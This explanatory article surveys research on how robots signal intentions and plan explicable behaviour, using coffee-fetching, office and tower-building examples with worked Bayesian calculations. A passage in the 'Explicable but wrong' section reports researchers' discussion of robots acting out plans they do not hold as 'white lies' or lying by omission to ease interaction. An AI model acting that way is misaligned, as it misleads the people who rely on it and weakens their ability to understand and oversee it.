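# How robots signal their intentions when their plans look inexplicable

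## Why a good robot plan can look senseless to the person watching

Intention signalling is a family of methods by which robots tell the people around them what their coming actions are for. It draws on human-robot interaction and automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program works out a whole sequence of actions before carrying any out. Signalling is useful because a robot can choose the best available plan and still baffle the person it works for.

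*Behavior Explanation as Intention Signaling in Human-Robot Teaming* (Gong and Zhang, 2018) gives an example of this. A person asks a household robot for a cup of coffee and expects it to drive to the kitchen, make the coffee and come back. Instead, the robot heads for a locker in the living room, because the coffee maker ended up there after its last use. The person has no idea what the robot is doing until it comes out carrying the coffee maker.

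The person was confused because the robot planned with a different description of the home from the one the person had in mind. The robot understood the request and did not malfunction.

### Two models of one errand

A planning problem, as Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, set it out, has five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false ("the coffee maker is in the kitchen"), a set of actions, a starting situation, a goal, and a cost for each action. Every action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must hold before the robot can perform it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If s is the set of facts true at some moment, the robot can perform a only when pre(a) ⊆ s, and afterwards the true facts are

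(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

A robot can brew coffee only if it and a working coffee maker are both in the kitchen. These are the action's preconditions, and its effect is that the robot has a cup of coffee. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is true after the last action. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no valid plan costs less.

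The errand involves two such problems. The robot plans with its own model, M_R. The person watching, or observer, has a model of the robot, M_H, which consists of what the observer believes the robot's starting situation, goal, actions and costs to be. The robot cannot read M_H directly, so it has to work with an estimate. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) describe this as a second-order theory of mind, because the robot represents what the observer thinks the robot's goal is.

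An example with invented costs shows how much the cost of the same plan can differ between the two models. Suppose the person is in the study. Driving between the study and the kitchen costs 4, between the study and the living room 3, and between the living room and the kitchen 3. Taking the coffee maker out of the locker costs 1, brewing costs 5, and handing over the cup costs 1.

| Plan | Cost in M_R (coffee maker in the locker) | Cost in M_H (coffee maker in the kitchen) |
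| --- | --- | --- |
| Kitchen, brew, return, hand over | impossible | 14 |
| Living room, fetch coffee maker, kitchen, brew, return, hand over | 17 | impossible |
| Kitchen, living room, fetch coffee maker, kitchen, brew, return, hand over | 21 | impossible |

The robot's optimal plan costs 17, but it fails in M_H because the person believes the locker is empty. The same plan would look merely wasteful if the household owned two coffee makers, one in each place, and the kitchen one had broken without the person knowing. Both of the first two plans would then work in M_H, at costs of 14 and 17, so the trip to the living room would seem to waste three units of effort, even though it is still the lowest-cost plan in M_R.

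So a plan's optimality in M_R does not by itself make the plan understandable to the observer. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats behaviour that fits the user's expectations as needing no explanation, while behaviour that is optimal but unexpected may well need one. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes the best move on a chessboard, which startles us because it clashes with our model of toddlers.

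### Where the models come apart

In the coffee errand, the models differ in a starting fact, but they can also differ in the actions available to the robot or in its goal. If the robot's arm is too weak to pull open the kitchen door, it will go round by another entrance, and someone who assumes it can open doors will see an aimless loop. Or the robot may have a standing order to empty the living-room locker, so the trip serves a second purpose the person doesn't know about.

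In an example from *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), a robot has to darken a room that is too bright. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may have the lowest cost for a robot that has trouble moving about, but the people in the room may not know that. Telling them would help them understand the choice, but they would hardly welcome it. People's expectations of a robot are separate from their preferences, and Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) warn in *Explicability?*, a taxonomy of the field, that early experiments which asked people to label robot behaviour could easily have collected preferences instead of expectations.

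Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, sort the differences differently, separating knowledge about objects from knowledge about actions, and general knowledge from knowledge of the current scene. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. A user may wrongly assume that the robot can recognise thermos bottles, that it has spotted the one on the table, that it can pour from bottles, or that it can pour from this bottle now. The paper also covers users who ask why the robot cannot do something it can in fact do.

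Their work is also useful because M_R may be the model that is wrong. In their system, a user can correct a robot that has recorded a microwave as open when it is shut. Similarly, if somebody moved the coffee maker back to the kitchen this morning, the robot's trip to the living room is an error, and the person's puzzlement is the most useful sign of it available.

Some errors in M_H begin with the robot's looks. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) compared three domestic service robots that differed in how human they looked. The more human-like the robot, the more people expected its explanations to refer to mental capacities. This is a correlation about expected explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about M_H, but it suggests that a face on a coffee robot may lead its owner to think it can perceive or understand things it can't.

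An observer can also be puzzled despite agreeing with the robot about the facts, the available actions, the goal and how much effort each action takes. If the robot has to make six stops around the house before returning with the coffee, it can make them in 720 different orders, and the best one may start by driving away from the nearest stop. A person who knows the layout perfectly may not be able to find that route, or to see that it is the best one. Correcting the person's beliefs wouldn't help, because none of them is false.

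Researchers have paid this case much less attention. In *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan (2023) names three asymmetries between a system and its users, in knowledge, inferential ability and vocabulary. In *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024) reviewed 46 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2023. They found that the overwhelming majority modelled what people know, a few modelled how people reason, and even fewer modelled the terms in which people think about the task. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that the original work on correcting an observer's beliefs assumed a user who reasons as well as the planner, though later work began to relax this assumption. Models learned from people's reactions are a partial exception. Chakraborti and colleagues note that such models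 probably absorb some human limits without representing them explicitly.

### Explicable, legible, predictable

Three words describe behaviour that an observer can make sense of. They sound alike and mean different things.

Behaviour is explicable when it matches what an observer who already knows the robot's goal expects it to do. Sreedharan and colleagues define a plan as more explicable the smaller its distance from the nearest plan the observer expects. If distance is the difference in cost, the detour in the home with two coffee makers has a distance of 3 from the expected plan.

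Behaviour is predictable when an observer who knows the goal and has seen the steps so far can foresee the next ones. The predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of ways to finish the plan that are still possible in M_H. Behaviour is legible when an observer who does not know the goal can infer it early and correctly from that behaviour, so a legibility score rises as fewer candidate goals remain.

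One variant of the errand shows how explicability, predictability and legibility differ. The coffee maker is back in the kitchen and the two models match. From the study, the robot can reach the kitchen through the hall at a cost of 4 or through the dining room at a cost of 7. The hall also leads to the laundry room, where the robot has other work, while the dining room leads only to the kitchen. The person who ordered coffee expects the robot to take the hall, so that route is explicable. It is also predictable, since the person could have named it beforehand. But it isn't legible, because a visitor who did not hear the order can't tell whether the robot is going for coffee or laundry until it turns off. The dining room route is legible, because the visitor knows at once where the robot is heading, but it is inexplicable to the person who ordered the coffee, who wonders why the robot is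 taking the long way. Once the robot is inside the dining room, the rest of its route is also predictable, because there is only one way to go. In the kitchen, the robot can grind the beans first or fill the water tank first at equal cost, so either order is explicable, but the person can't predict which it will choose.

Chakraborti and colleagues drew these distinctions in 2018 partly because earlier papers had used the terms inconsistently. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa had tied legibility and predictability to opposite inferences. Legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action, as when someone sees beans go into a grinder and infers that the goal is coffee. Predictable motion supports the inference from goal to action, as when someone who knows the goal is coffee expects beans to go into a grinder. Their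 "predictable" therefore means "matching what the observer expects", which is close to what planning researchers later called "explicable". Zhang and colleagues, however, considered Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility analogous to their own predictability.

Explicability can be measured in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the observer can attach a task label, such as "make coffee", to each action, and in their evaluation they score a plan by the share of actions that receive one. If only the opening drive to the living room goes unlabelled, the six-action coffee plan scores 5/6. This measure is convenient because it needs no explicit copy of M_H. Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person could label every action in a plan without ever having expected that plan. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses an even simpler measure. It lists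 the expected successors of each action and counts an action as surprising when it is not on the previous action's list.

Under any of these measures, opening actions that looked inexplicable can become explicable after the robot takes a few more, and the reverse can happen too. This is either because the observer works out reasoning that was too hard to follow at first, or because the new actions change M_H. For example, the robot's return with the coffee maker changes M_H by showing the person where the coffee maker had been.

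### An older kind of human-aware planning

Planning researchers were already building robots that took people into account, which they called human-aware planning. In the older sense of the term, the robot models what a person is trying to do and will do next, then works out how to help or keep out of the way. For example, a robot might put off vacuuming because someone is asleep, or a coffee robot might wait in the hall because it has inferred that its owner is about to use the kitchen.

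Zhang and colleagues describe their problem as one level deeper, because the robot has to model how the person sees it. A robot could predict its owner's every movement and still bewilder them by driving to the living room. Tulli and colleagues trace how the label widened from inferring people's goals to a broader range of mental models. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati argue that a robot needs a model of what people can do and a model of what they believe, since it can predict how they will perceive its plan only by using the second.

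### What the robot can do about it

A robot whose estimate of M_H shows trouble ahead has six broad options:

- It can do what the person expects even if that costs more, which is explicable planning.
- It can give an intention signal, a message that tells the person what the coming step is for.
- It can correct just those beliefs that make the plan look wrong, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, formulated as changing the human's model until the plan is optimal in it.
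- It can show its future steps by projection, placing visual marks on the real workspace with a projector or a headset.
- It can move in a telling way, so that the motion itself gives away the goal.
- It can stay silent and let its later actions explain the earlier ones.

In the coffee errand, the robot can't follow the plan the person expects, which totals 14, because that plan is impossible in M_R. It can only imitate the plan's opening by driving to the kitchen first and then to the living room, for a total of 21. This is 4 more than the optimal plan, and it only delays the person's confusion, unless the person also notices that the kitchen has no coffee maker. Chakraborti and colleagues observe that when the expected plan is infeasible, communication is the only way left to reach common ground.

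*Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023) distinguishes explicit communication, such as speech or projected marks, from implicit communication through the robot's motion. Motion would help little here, because even if the person can clearly see that the robot is heading for the living room, they still don't know why.

In *Robot Signaling its Intentions in Human-Robot Teaming*, a short companion paper from 2018, Gong and Zhang have the robot announce before it leaves that it is going to the living room to fetch the coffee maker. They present signalling as a method that changes neither the plan nor the person's model. They are right about the plan, but the claim about the person's model is too strong for their own example, because anyone who hears the announcement also learns where the coffee maker is. Signalling an intention and correcting a belief can therefore take nearly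 the same words, even though the robot has to work out what the step is for to do the first and which belief is false to do the second.

If the robot announced every step, it would not have to choose which ones to announce, but Gong and Zhang warn that this can add considerably to the listener's mental load. Saying nothing gives the listener no message to process, and in the coffee errand it works in the end, as long as the person does not call the robot back before it reaches the locker.

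## An office robot: what an observer infers from an odd move

The person decides from the robot's first move whether to call it back before it reaches the locker. They might conclude that it has broken down, or guess that the coffee maker is no longer in the kitchen. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes such guesses as a calculation with probabilities. Its example is an office robot that delivers coffee and mail and empties the bins, while a floor manager watches to make sure it is working properly.

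The manager has seen the robot before and expects it to be fetching either coffee or mail, but knows it may have other jobs. The example simplifies the office to a grid on which the robot can move only down, left or right and never enters the same cell twice. This keeps the number of possible routes small.

### Several hypotheses and an unknown one

Until now, M_H has been a single description of the robot. The floor manager has at least two, one in which the goal is coffee and one in which it is mail. Sreedharan and colleagues add a further hypothesis, M0, that the robot's real model is none of those the observer has in mind. An observer might turn to M0 because the robot seems to have malfunctioned, or because they never knew it well. M0 gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random. The researchers assume that observers initially consider M0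 less likely than the hypotheses they can name.

Each hypothesis M has a prior, P(M), which is how probable the observer thinks it is before the robot moves. It also has a likelihood, P(moves | M), which is how probable the observed moves would be if M were true. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the observer's belief after seeing the moves:

P(M | moves) = P(moves | M) × P(M) / Σ P(moves | M′) × P(M′)

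The sum runs over all the hypotheses, including M0. Explicability is the probability left on everything except M0:

E(moves) = 1 − P(M0 | moves)

Adding M0 changes which routes count as legible. Suppose the robot is going for coffee and tries to make this clear to the manager early. Older methods compared only the named goals, so they could send the robot on a long detour to a spot where it can no longer reach the mail. Coffee is then the only named goal it can still reach, even if the detour is a bad way to get there. But a manager who allows for M0 may well decide that something has gone wrong.

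The explicability score counts all the named hypotheses, while the legibility score counts only those that have the robot's true goal. Legibility can therefore never be higher than explicability, so an inexplicable route is also illegible.

### How the older distance score follows

The likelihoods have to come from somewhere. A common choice is the noisy-rational model, in which the observer expects the robot to favour cheap plans without always picking the cheapest:

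P(τ | M) ∝ e^(−β × C(τ))

Here τ is a plan, C(τ) is its cost in M, and β sets how strongly the observer expects low costs to win. If τ* is the cheapest plan in M_H, multiplying by the constant e^(β × C(τ*)) gives

P(τ | M_H) ∝ e^(−β × (C(τ) − C(τ*)))

The difference in the exponent is the distance from the expected plan, measured in cost. Suppose the observer has only one named hypothesis, M_H, and sees the whole plan. Because M0 gives every plan the same probability, the posterior on M_H rises whenever the distance shrinks. The new score therefore ranks plans in the same order as the old one.

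In the home with two coffee makers, the expected plan had a cost of 14 and the detour through the living room had a cost of 17. With β = 1, the person considers the detour about 0.05 times as likely as the expected plan (e^(−3)). With β = 0.1, the figure is 0.74, so the detour would hardly surprise them. At β = 0, every plan is equally likely whatever its cost, which is M0. As β grows without limit, only the lowest-cost plans keep any probability, so each plan is either expected or not.

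Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* that a low β can also represent the observer's own limits, because some people can't tell which of two similar plans has the lower cost. This partly accounts for the owner who can't find the best order for six stops. But it is a crude fix, because it treats all plans of equal cost alike, while a person may find one obvious and another baffling.

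The two scores come apart when the observer can think of other good plans. A distance of 3 stays 3 whatever else the robot could have done, but probabilities have to add up to one. With β = 1, if the direct plan and the detour are the only options in M_H, the detour has a probability of 4.7%. If there are also three routes that cost 15, it drops to 2.3%. The detour is now more surprising, because the robot has passed over more plans that were better. (This assumes that M0's probability for the detour barely changes, which is reasonable if the robot could do hundreds of other things anyway.)

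### The coffee errand in numbers

The same calculation works for the coffee errand, again with invented probabilities. Before the robot drives to the living room, the person is almost sure that the coffee maker is in the kitchen, thinks there is a small chance that the robot is faulty or otherwise beyond their understanding, and hardly considers that the coffee maker might be in the living room.

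| | Coffee maker in kitchen | Coffee maker in living room | M0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Probability of driving to the living room | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Prior × probability of the drive | 0.000945 | 0.00475 | 0.01 |
| Posterior after the drive | 6% | 30% | 64% |

The 0.2 under M0 is the probability that a robot choosing among five rooms at random would pick this one. The drive is almost five times as likely under the true hypothesis as under M0, but M0 remains more probable because its prior was ten times as large. Explicability is 36%.

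Now the robot also announces, "I am fetching the coffee maker." Suppose it would say this with probability 0.9 if the coffee maker were in the living room, and 0.01 under each of the other hypotheses. Multiplying these into the third row of the table gives the true hypothesis 97.5% and M0 about 2%. (This treats the words and the drive as independent pieces of evidence within each hypothesis.)

The announcement is strong evidence of a real errand because a robot with one is ninety times as likely to make it as a faulty robot (M0). If a faulty robot were just as likely to make it, with probability 0.9, the probability of M0 would stay near 68%. It would rise slightly, because the announcement is still evidence against the coffee maker being in the kitchen, and M0 gains part of the probability lost by that hypothesis. The strength of the signal therefore depends on how likely a robot without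 a real errand is to send it. A robot that announces a sensible-sounding errand whether or not it has one will not reassure observers who know it does this.

The final probabilities are the same whether the robot speaks before or after it sets off, but the probabilities along the way differ. If it speaks first, the probability of M0 falls from 5% to 3.5% and then to about 2%. If it speaks on the way, that probability first rises to 64%, and the person may call the robot back. The 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues accounts for this by using a weighted sum of the probability of M0 over all the steps of a plan.

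Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) discuss communication only briefly, suggesting that a robot can raise its explicability and legibility by telling people about its model, and its predictability by telling them about its plan. They think their probabilistic version also allows other kinds of help, such as a simplified model or a causal chain that is easier to check than the whole plan. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues add a message's content directly to M_H and look for messages that raise the plan's score in the updated model. This works if the person believes the robot, but it doesn't cover the case where M0 stays near 68%.

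*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* extends the probabilistic approach. Its robot chooses words that make its true plan and beliefs more probable in its estimate of M_H. It measures the remaining gap with cross-entropy, which compares two probability distributions. The method assumes the user already knows how the robot plans.

In the basic account, the observer doesn't expect the robot to be thinking about them. Once they know that it is trying to communicate, they may forgive an odd route because they take it for a message. But they are then reasoning about what the robot believes about their own beliefs, which is harder to model. A 2021 follow-up paper added that communication makes most sense when people do expect the robot to have a model of them.

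### Explicable but wrong

A high explicability score means that the observer has a hypothesis that fits the robot's behavior, but that hypothesis may be false. Suppose the robot's charger is also in the living room, and the person assigns a prior of 0.04 to the robot going to charge, which lowers the kitchen's prior from 0.945 to 0.905. A robot that needs charging would drive to the living room with probability 0.95. After seeing the drive, the person assigns 71% to the charging hypothesis, 19% to M0, and 9% to the true explanation.

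Explicability has risen from 36% to 81%, while the probability of the correct explanation has dropped from 30% to 9%. The person is no longer puzzled, but they may make their own coffee because they are less likely to understand what the robot is doing.

Chakraborti and colleagues note in their taxonomy that a plan can be explicable even when the observer is wrong about the robot's goal, for instance if the robot happens to achieve the expected goal while pursuing another. Sreedharan and colleagues connect explicability with deception. An observer can't distinguish behaviour that leads to a true conclusion from behaviour that leads to a false one. A robot that acts out a plan from a model it doesn't have strengthens the observer's false belief. They suggest that one could call such plans "white lies", because their only purpose is to make the interaction easier. They regard it as lying by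 omission if the robot considers only plans that are optimal for it and picks the one closest to what the observer expects.

False beliefs matter more if the person will see the robot again. The observer can carry the posterior over goals and future steps from one encounter to the next. M0 is harder to carry over because it shows only that the observer was wrong, not what they now believe. Someone who has seen one strange trip to the living room will probably be less surprised by the next, since they will have come up with an explanation for the first, but the robot can't infer that explanation from the value of M0.

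### Three studies with drawn maps

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their account on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants looked at pictures of routes on a grid, so the studies are better evidence of how people judge a drawn route than of how they react to a robot in the room.

The first study tested whether better alternatives make the same detour more surprising. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps side by side, one of which allowed more routes to the goal, and rated the robot's plan on each from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). Of 34 usable responses, the researchers kept the 22 from participants who said they expected a straight route. The average rating was 8.23 on the map with more routes and 7.59 on the other (p = 0.04). The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and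 the analysis excludes about a third of the usable responses.

The second study asked whether it matters how many hypotheses fit. One group saw the start of a route that could lead to either coffee or mail, and another group saw one that could lead only to coffee. The authors calculated almost identical explicability scores for the two, 0.991 and 0.990. For the first, they reasoned that coffee and mail each allow two routes, one of which begins in the way shown, so the likelihood is 0.5 under each. A random robot has about 23 routes, nine of which begin that way, which gives 0.39. With priors of 0.445 for coffee, 0.445 for mail and 0.01 for M0, nearly all the probability stays on the named goals. (These priors add up to 0.9, but only their ratios affect the result.)

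On a seven-point scale of surprise, the 32 people in the first group averaged 2.22 and the 31 in the second averaged 1.87. The researchers had predicted no difference and took the p-value of 0.4 as support. With groups this small, though, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

The third study produced the clearest result. Participants had to guess the robot's goal from the start of its route. They were told that the robot might have other tasks, and the map showed a plant and a bin that were never mentioned. One route veered so far to the side that the robot could no longer reach the mail, which older legibility methods would treat as strong evidence for coffee. Of the 30 people who saw it, 27 answered that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail. Of the 31 who saw a more ordinary route to the coffee, 28 guessed correctly.

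This is good evidence that a telling detour can backfire when people aren't sure they know all the possible goals, but it is weaker evidence for M0 itself. The instructions had suggested that there might be other tasks, and each route headed toward an unrelated object. Some people who answered "neither" may have thought the robot was going to the bin, which is a definite hypothesis and makes the route explicable.

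### How people read actions

The account's model of the observer comes from psychology. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs back. She may be acting erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand we didn't notice. They propose that we choose between such explanations by running planning backwards. Planning finds actions that achieve a goal efficiently, and the observer asks which goal would have made the observed actions efficient.

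They tested this with animated dots moving through simple mazes towards goals marked A, B and C. In the first experiment, sixteen participants rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused. In the second, sixteen participants rated the goals for an earlier point on a path they had already seen. When a maze had a wall with a gap in it and the dot went round the wall instead of through the gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for B, because the gap was the short way there. They were inferring the dot's goal partly from a route it hadn't taken.

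The best version of the model allowed the dot to change its goal along the way. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.97 in the first experiment and 0.95 in the second. But a simple rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96 and 0.91. The evidence for inverse planning therefore comes mostly from a few trials designed to distinguish the model from the rule. In these trials, the dot's latest steps fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the path as a whole. The simple rule can't explain this difference because it considers only the latest steps.

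A model with a single fixed goal did much worse, at 0.82 and 0.57. It could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a low β. Baker and colleagues also tried a model with subgoals, which can explain a detour as a stop on the way to the final goal. The coffee robot's trip to the living room is such a stop. An observer who can't think of a subgoal there will probably attribute the trip to noise or a fault.

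Infants already seem to interpret actions by their efficiency. In *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, Gergely and Csibra (2003) propose that one-year-olds take a "teleological stance", in which they relate an action to a goal and to the constraints of the situation, and assume that it is the most efficient action available, without having to attribute thoughts to anyone. Baker and colleagues report that infants who know any two of the action, the goal and the surroundings can infer the third, even when the actor is a moving shape on a screen. By the age of five, according to Liu and Spelke (2017), children attribute beliefs and desires to people by assuming that they plan for the best outcome. Liu and Spelke regard the origins of this ability as an open question.

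The same inference could solve the coffee puzzle. The person knows that the robot's goal is coffee and that it is driving to the living room. If the drive is efficient, something needed for coffee must be in the living room. But this conclusion depends on trusting that the robot is efficient, and M0 is the possibility that it isn't.

People do seem to read robots in much the same way, though they sometimes overestimate them. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched a learning robot credited it with a detailed understanding of its surroundings, and the paper warns that such inferences can cause problems when they don't match the robot's real state. People can also read the same move differently. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a study of a robot tutor, all 20 people in one group reported that the robot had looked around. Twelve believed that it had noticed a bystander,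 six were unsure, and two thought it had not. A robot that relied on one average M_H would be wrong about many of them.

### Are observers really Bayesian?

Many psychologists doubt that people reason like this. Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that researchers can alter a Bayesian model's priors and likelihoods until it fits whatever data they have, which makes it unfalsifiable, and that such models rarely predict better than the alternatives. The Bayesian model's narrow lead over the simple rule in Baker and colleagues' mazes gives the second claim some support. The result of the coffee example is also easy to change. The theory allows a prior for M0 of either 0.05 or 0.005, but choosing the lower one and adding the difference to the kitchen's prior reduces M0's posterior after the drive from 64% to 15%.

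Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the critics had misdescribed what Bayesian models are for and hadn't tested them against any specific alternative. According to Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Griffiths and colleagues hold that few researchers think the brain really carries out Bayesian calculations and that most use the models as statistical tools.

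A tool is enough for a robot if it predicts which moves will puzzle people, but this makes it more important to estimate the numbers from data. Sreedharan and colleagues assumed their priors and did not estimate β from participants' answers, so their studies test the direction of the effects but not their size.

Later work suggests that people do something in between. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, asked 100 people to guess which word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. An exact Bayesian observer would weigh between 145 and 807 possible words in each round. Their model instead generates a few words from the blocks, then discards any that the stacking would be an inefficient way to spell. On a measure of overlap with people's guesses, it scored 0.33 to 0.36, against 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing without the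 efficiency check. It matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time.

If people watch robots in the same way, the table for the coffee errand assumes that the observer considers more possibilities than people actually do. It gives the living room a prior of 0.005, which the robot's drive can increase. But a person with two guesses in mind may not have thought of the living room at all, and then the drive can't make it more probable. In that case, the announcement would both bring the right hypothesis to mind and make it more probable.

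Jung (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*. He accepts that inferring hidden goals and beliefs has helped robotics, but argues that it explains only some social situations. It treats an action's meaning as already there for a passive observer to decode. In Jung's view, an action has only a potential meaning, which becomes definite as people respond to it. He concludes that robots should learn to keep an interaction going and repair it when it goes wrong.

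His argument is conceptual and he reports no experiment, but he identifies a gap in the Bayesian account. The floor manager in the office only watches the robot, while the person waiting for coffee can ask it where it is going. Bayes' rule can treat the answer as more evidence, but it has no term for the decision to ask.

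## A tower-building robot: changing the plan to match expectations

People have less reason to ask a robot what it is doing if it does what they expect. In explicable planning, the robot therefore looks for a plan that is efficient but also close to what the observer expects. Zhang and colleagues first posted the method in 2015 and published it in 2017. They tested it on a robot that builds towers from blocks on a table.

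Some blocks are heavy and some are light. They look the same to a person, but the robot can tell them apart by their markers. Lifting a heavy block takes the robot more effort, so it may choose a longer plan that leaves the heavy block where it is. A person who doesn't know the weights sees the extra steps but not the reason for them.

Suppose one light block stands on another, a heavy block stands beside them, and the goal is a tower of three. The person expects the robot to lift the heavy block onto the other two, which takes two actions. But the robot can also move the upper light block onto the heavy one and then add the other light block, which takes four actions. If each action takes 1 unit of effort with a light block and 3 with a heavy one (invented figures), the short plan takes the robot 6 units and the long one takes 4.

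### Paying to be understood

Zhang and colleagues have the robot look for the plan π with the lowest value of

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π_H)

Here π_H is the plan the observer expects, dist measures how far the robot's plan is from it, and α sets how much weight the robot should give to being understood. At α = 0, the robot takes its optimal plan.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot can't work out π_H and measure the distance directly, because M_H is hidden in the observer's head and may describe the world in quite different terms from M_R. Instead, they estimate the distance from the share of actions that the observer can label with a task, the same score that gave the coffee plan 5/6. An action that serves several tasks can have several labels.

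Suppose the observer can't label the first action of the long plan, in which the robot takes apart a tower it is meant to be building. The score is then 3/4. If the distance is one minus the score, it is 0.25, and the long plan's total is 4 + 0.25α. The short plan's total stays at 6 because the observer can label every action in it. The robot therefore switches to the short plan once α is above 8. This threshold depends on the units used to measure effort, so a designer who switched to seconds or joules would have to choose α again.

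### How the robot learns the labels

The label people give an action depends on what came before it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a rover on a grid that has to put a resource in a storage area and observe two locations. The rover picks up a resource, and the person watching expects it to go to the storage area nearby. It drives elsewhere, which surprises the person, but they can still suppose it is going to observe something. Then it drives straight back. The person can't think of any task this serves, so they give the action no label.

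To predict such judgements, Zhang and colleagues use a linear-chain conditional random field, a statistical model that labels all the items in a sequence together. For a given plan, the probability of a sequence of labels is

(1/Z) × Π fit(label_i, action_i) × link(label_(i−1), label_i)

The "fit" part is high when a label suits an action and the situation it leads to, and the "link" part is high when one label often follows another. Z makes the probabilities of all possible label sequences add up to one. Training adjusts both parts to make the labels in a set of example plans as probable as possible.

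For instance, suppose the rover has just collected a resource and drives towards a spot that is close to both the storage area and an observation point. The drive fits "store" and "observe" equally well, with a value of 2 each, and fits "no label" with a value of 1. If "store" follows "collect" three times as readily as either alternative does, the products are 6, 2 and 1. The model then gives "store" a probability of 67%, "observe" 22% and "no label" 11%. (This considers only the one step. In a full plan, the later actions also affect the result.)

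The model is called a linear chain because it links each label only to its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues note that it therefore can't directly represent patterns such as driving back and forth, which are common in the rover world. The skip-chain model in Gong and Zhang's work on intention signals adds links between distant steps.

The learned labels then guide the search for a plan. At each step, the planner evaluates every situation the robot could reach with one more action. For each, it drafts a rough plan for finishing the job, ignoring whether one action might undo something another needs. It adds this draft to the steps already chosen, predicts labels for the whole sequence, and combines their score with an estimate of the work remaining. If the best situation improves on the current one, the planner keeps it and discards the others. This makes the search fast, but the planner may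 discard the start of a better plan.

### Results with towers and rovers

For the tower robot, the researchers wrote and labelled plans by hand for 23 problems, all with towers of three blocks. They turned these into about 15,000 training examples by swapping the names of the blocks. The optimal plan differed from the most explicable one in only four of the 23 problems.

They then made eight test problems with towers of three to five blocks, choosing cases where the robot was likely to look odd. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched videos of the robot carrying out two plans for each problem, one from an ordinary optimal planner and one from the explicable planner. They labelled each action and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10.

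| | Optimal planner | Explicable planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions given a task label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Average rating | 6.92 | 9.65 |

Both differences were significant (p < 0.001). The ratings are useful because they don't depend on labelling, and they favoured the same planner. But the gap would be smaller over a normal run of jobs, because the optimal plan looks fine in most of them. The only label available was "building tower", so the participants were judging whether each action helped build the tower. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much extra effort the explicable towers took.

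They do report this for the rover, in a simulation where a written rule replaced human labellers. The rover had up to six additional places to visit that the simulated observer didn't know about, and the rule left an action unlabelled if it didn't bring the known goal closer. Zhang and colleagues say their planner made plans about 10% longer, but their table shows a smaller increase. Over six trials, plans averaged 24.6 steps, about 6.5% more than the ordinary planner's 23.1, with increases in individual trials ranging from 0.4% to 11.6%. The planner was rewarded for predictability in these runs, although explicability also rose. The runs included only problems where the ordinary plan had a low predicted score, so the average increase over all problems could be lower.

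### When the robot knows what people expect

Learning labels avoids the need for a copy of M_H, but in some settings a designer can write one. Drivers, for example, largely agree on how a car should change lanes. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assume that the robot has M_H and can use it to generate the plans people expect. They compare the robot's plan with the nearest of these in three ways:

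- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans, ignoring their order.
- Causal link distance compares which actions produce a fact that the next action needs.
- State sequence distance compares the situations the plans pass through, step by step.

All three use the same basic formula. For two sets X and Y, the distance is

1 − |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

which is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. For state sequences, the planner averages this over the steps and counts any step that only the longer plan has as a distance of 1.

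A lane change shows why one measure isn't enough. The expected plan is to switch on the indicator and then edge left three times, but an autonomous car might edge left three times and then switch on the indicator. The action distance is 0 because both plans contain the same actions. But if we describe each state by just the car's position and whether the indicator is on, the plans differ in both after each of the first three steps and match only after the fourth, so the state sequence distance is 3/4.

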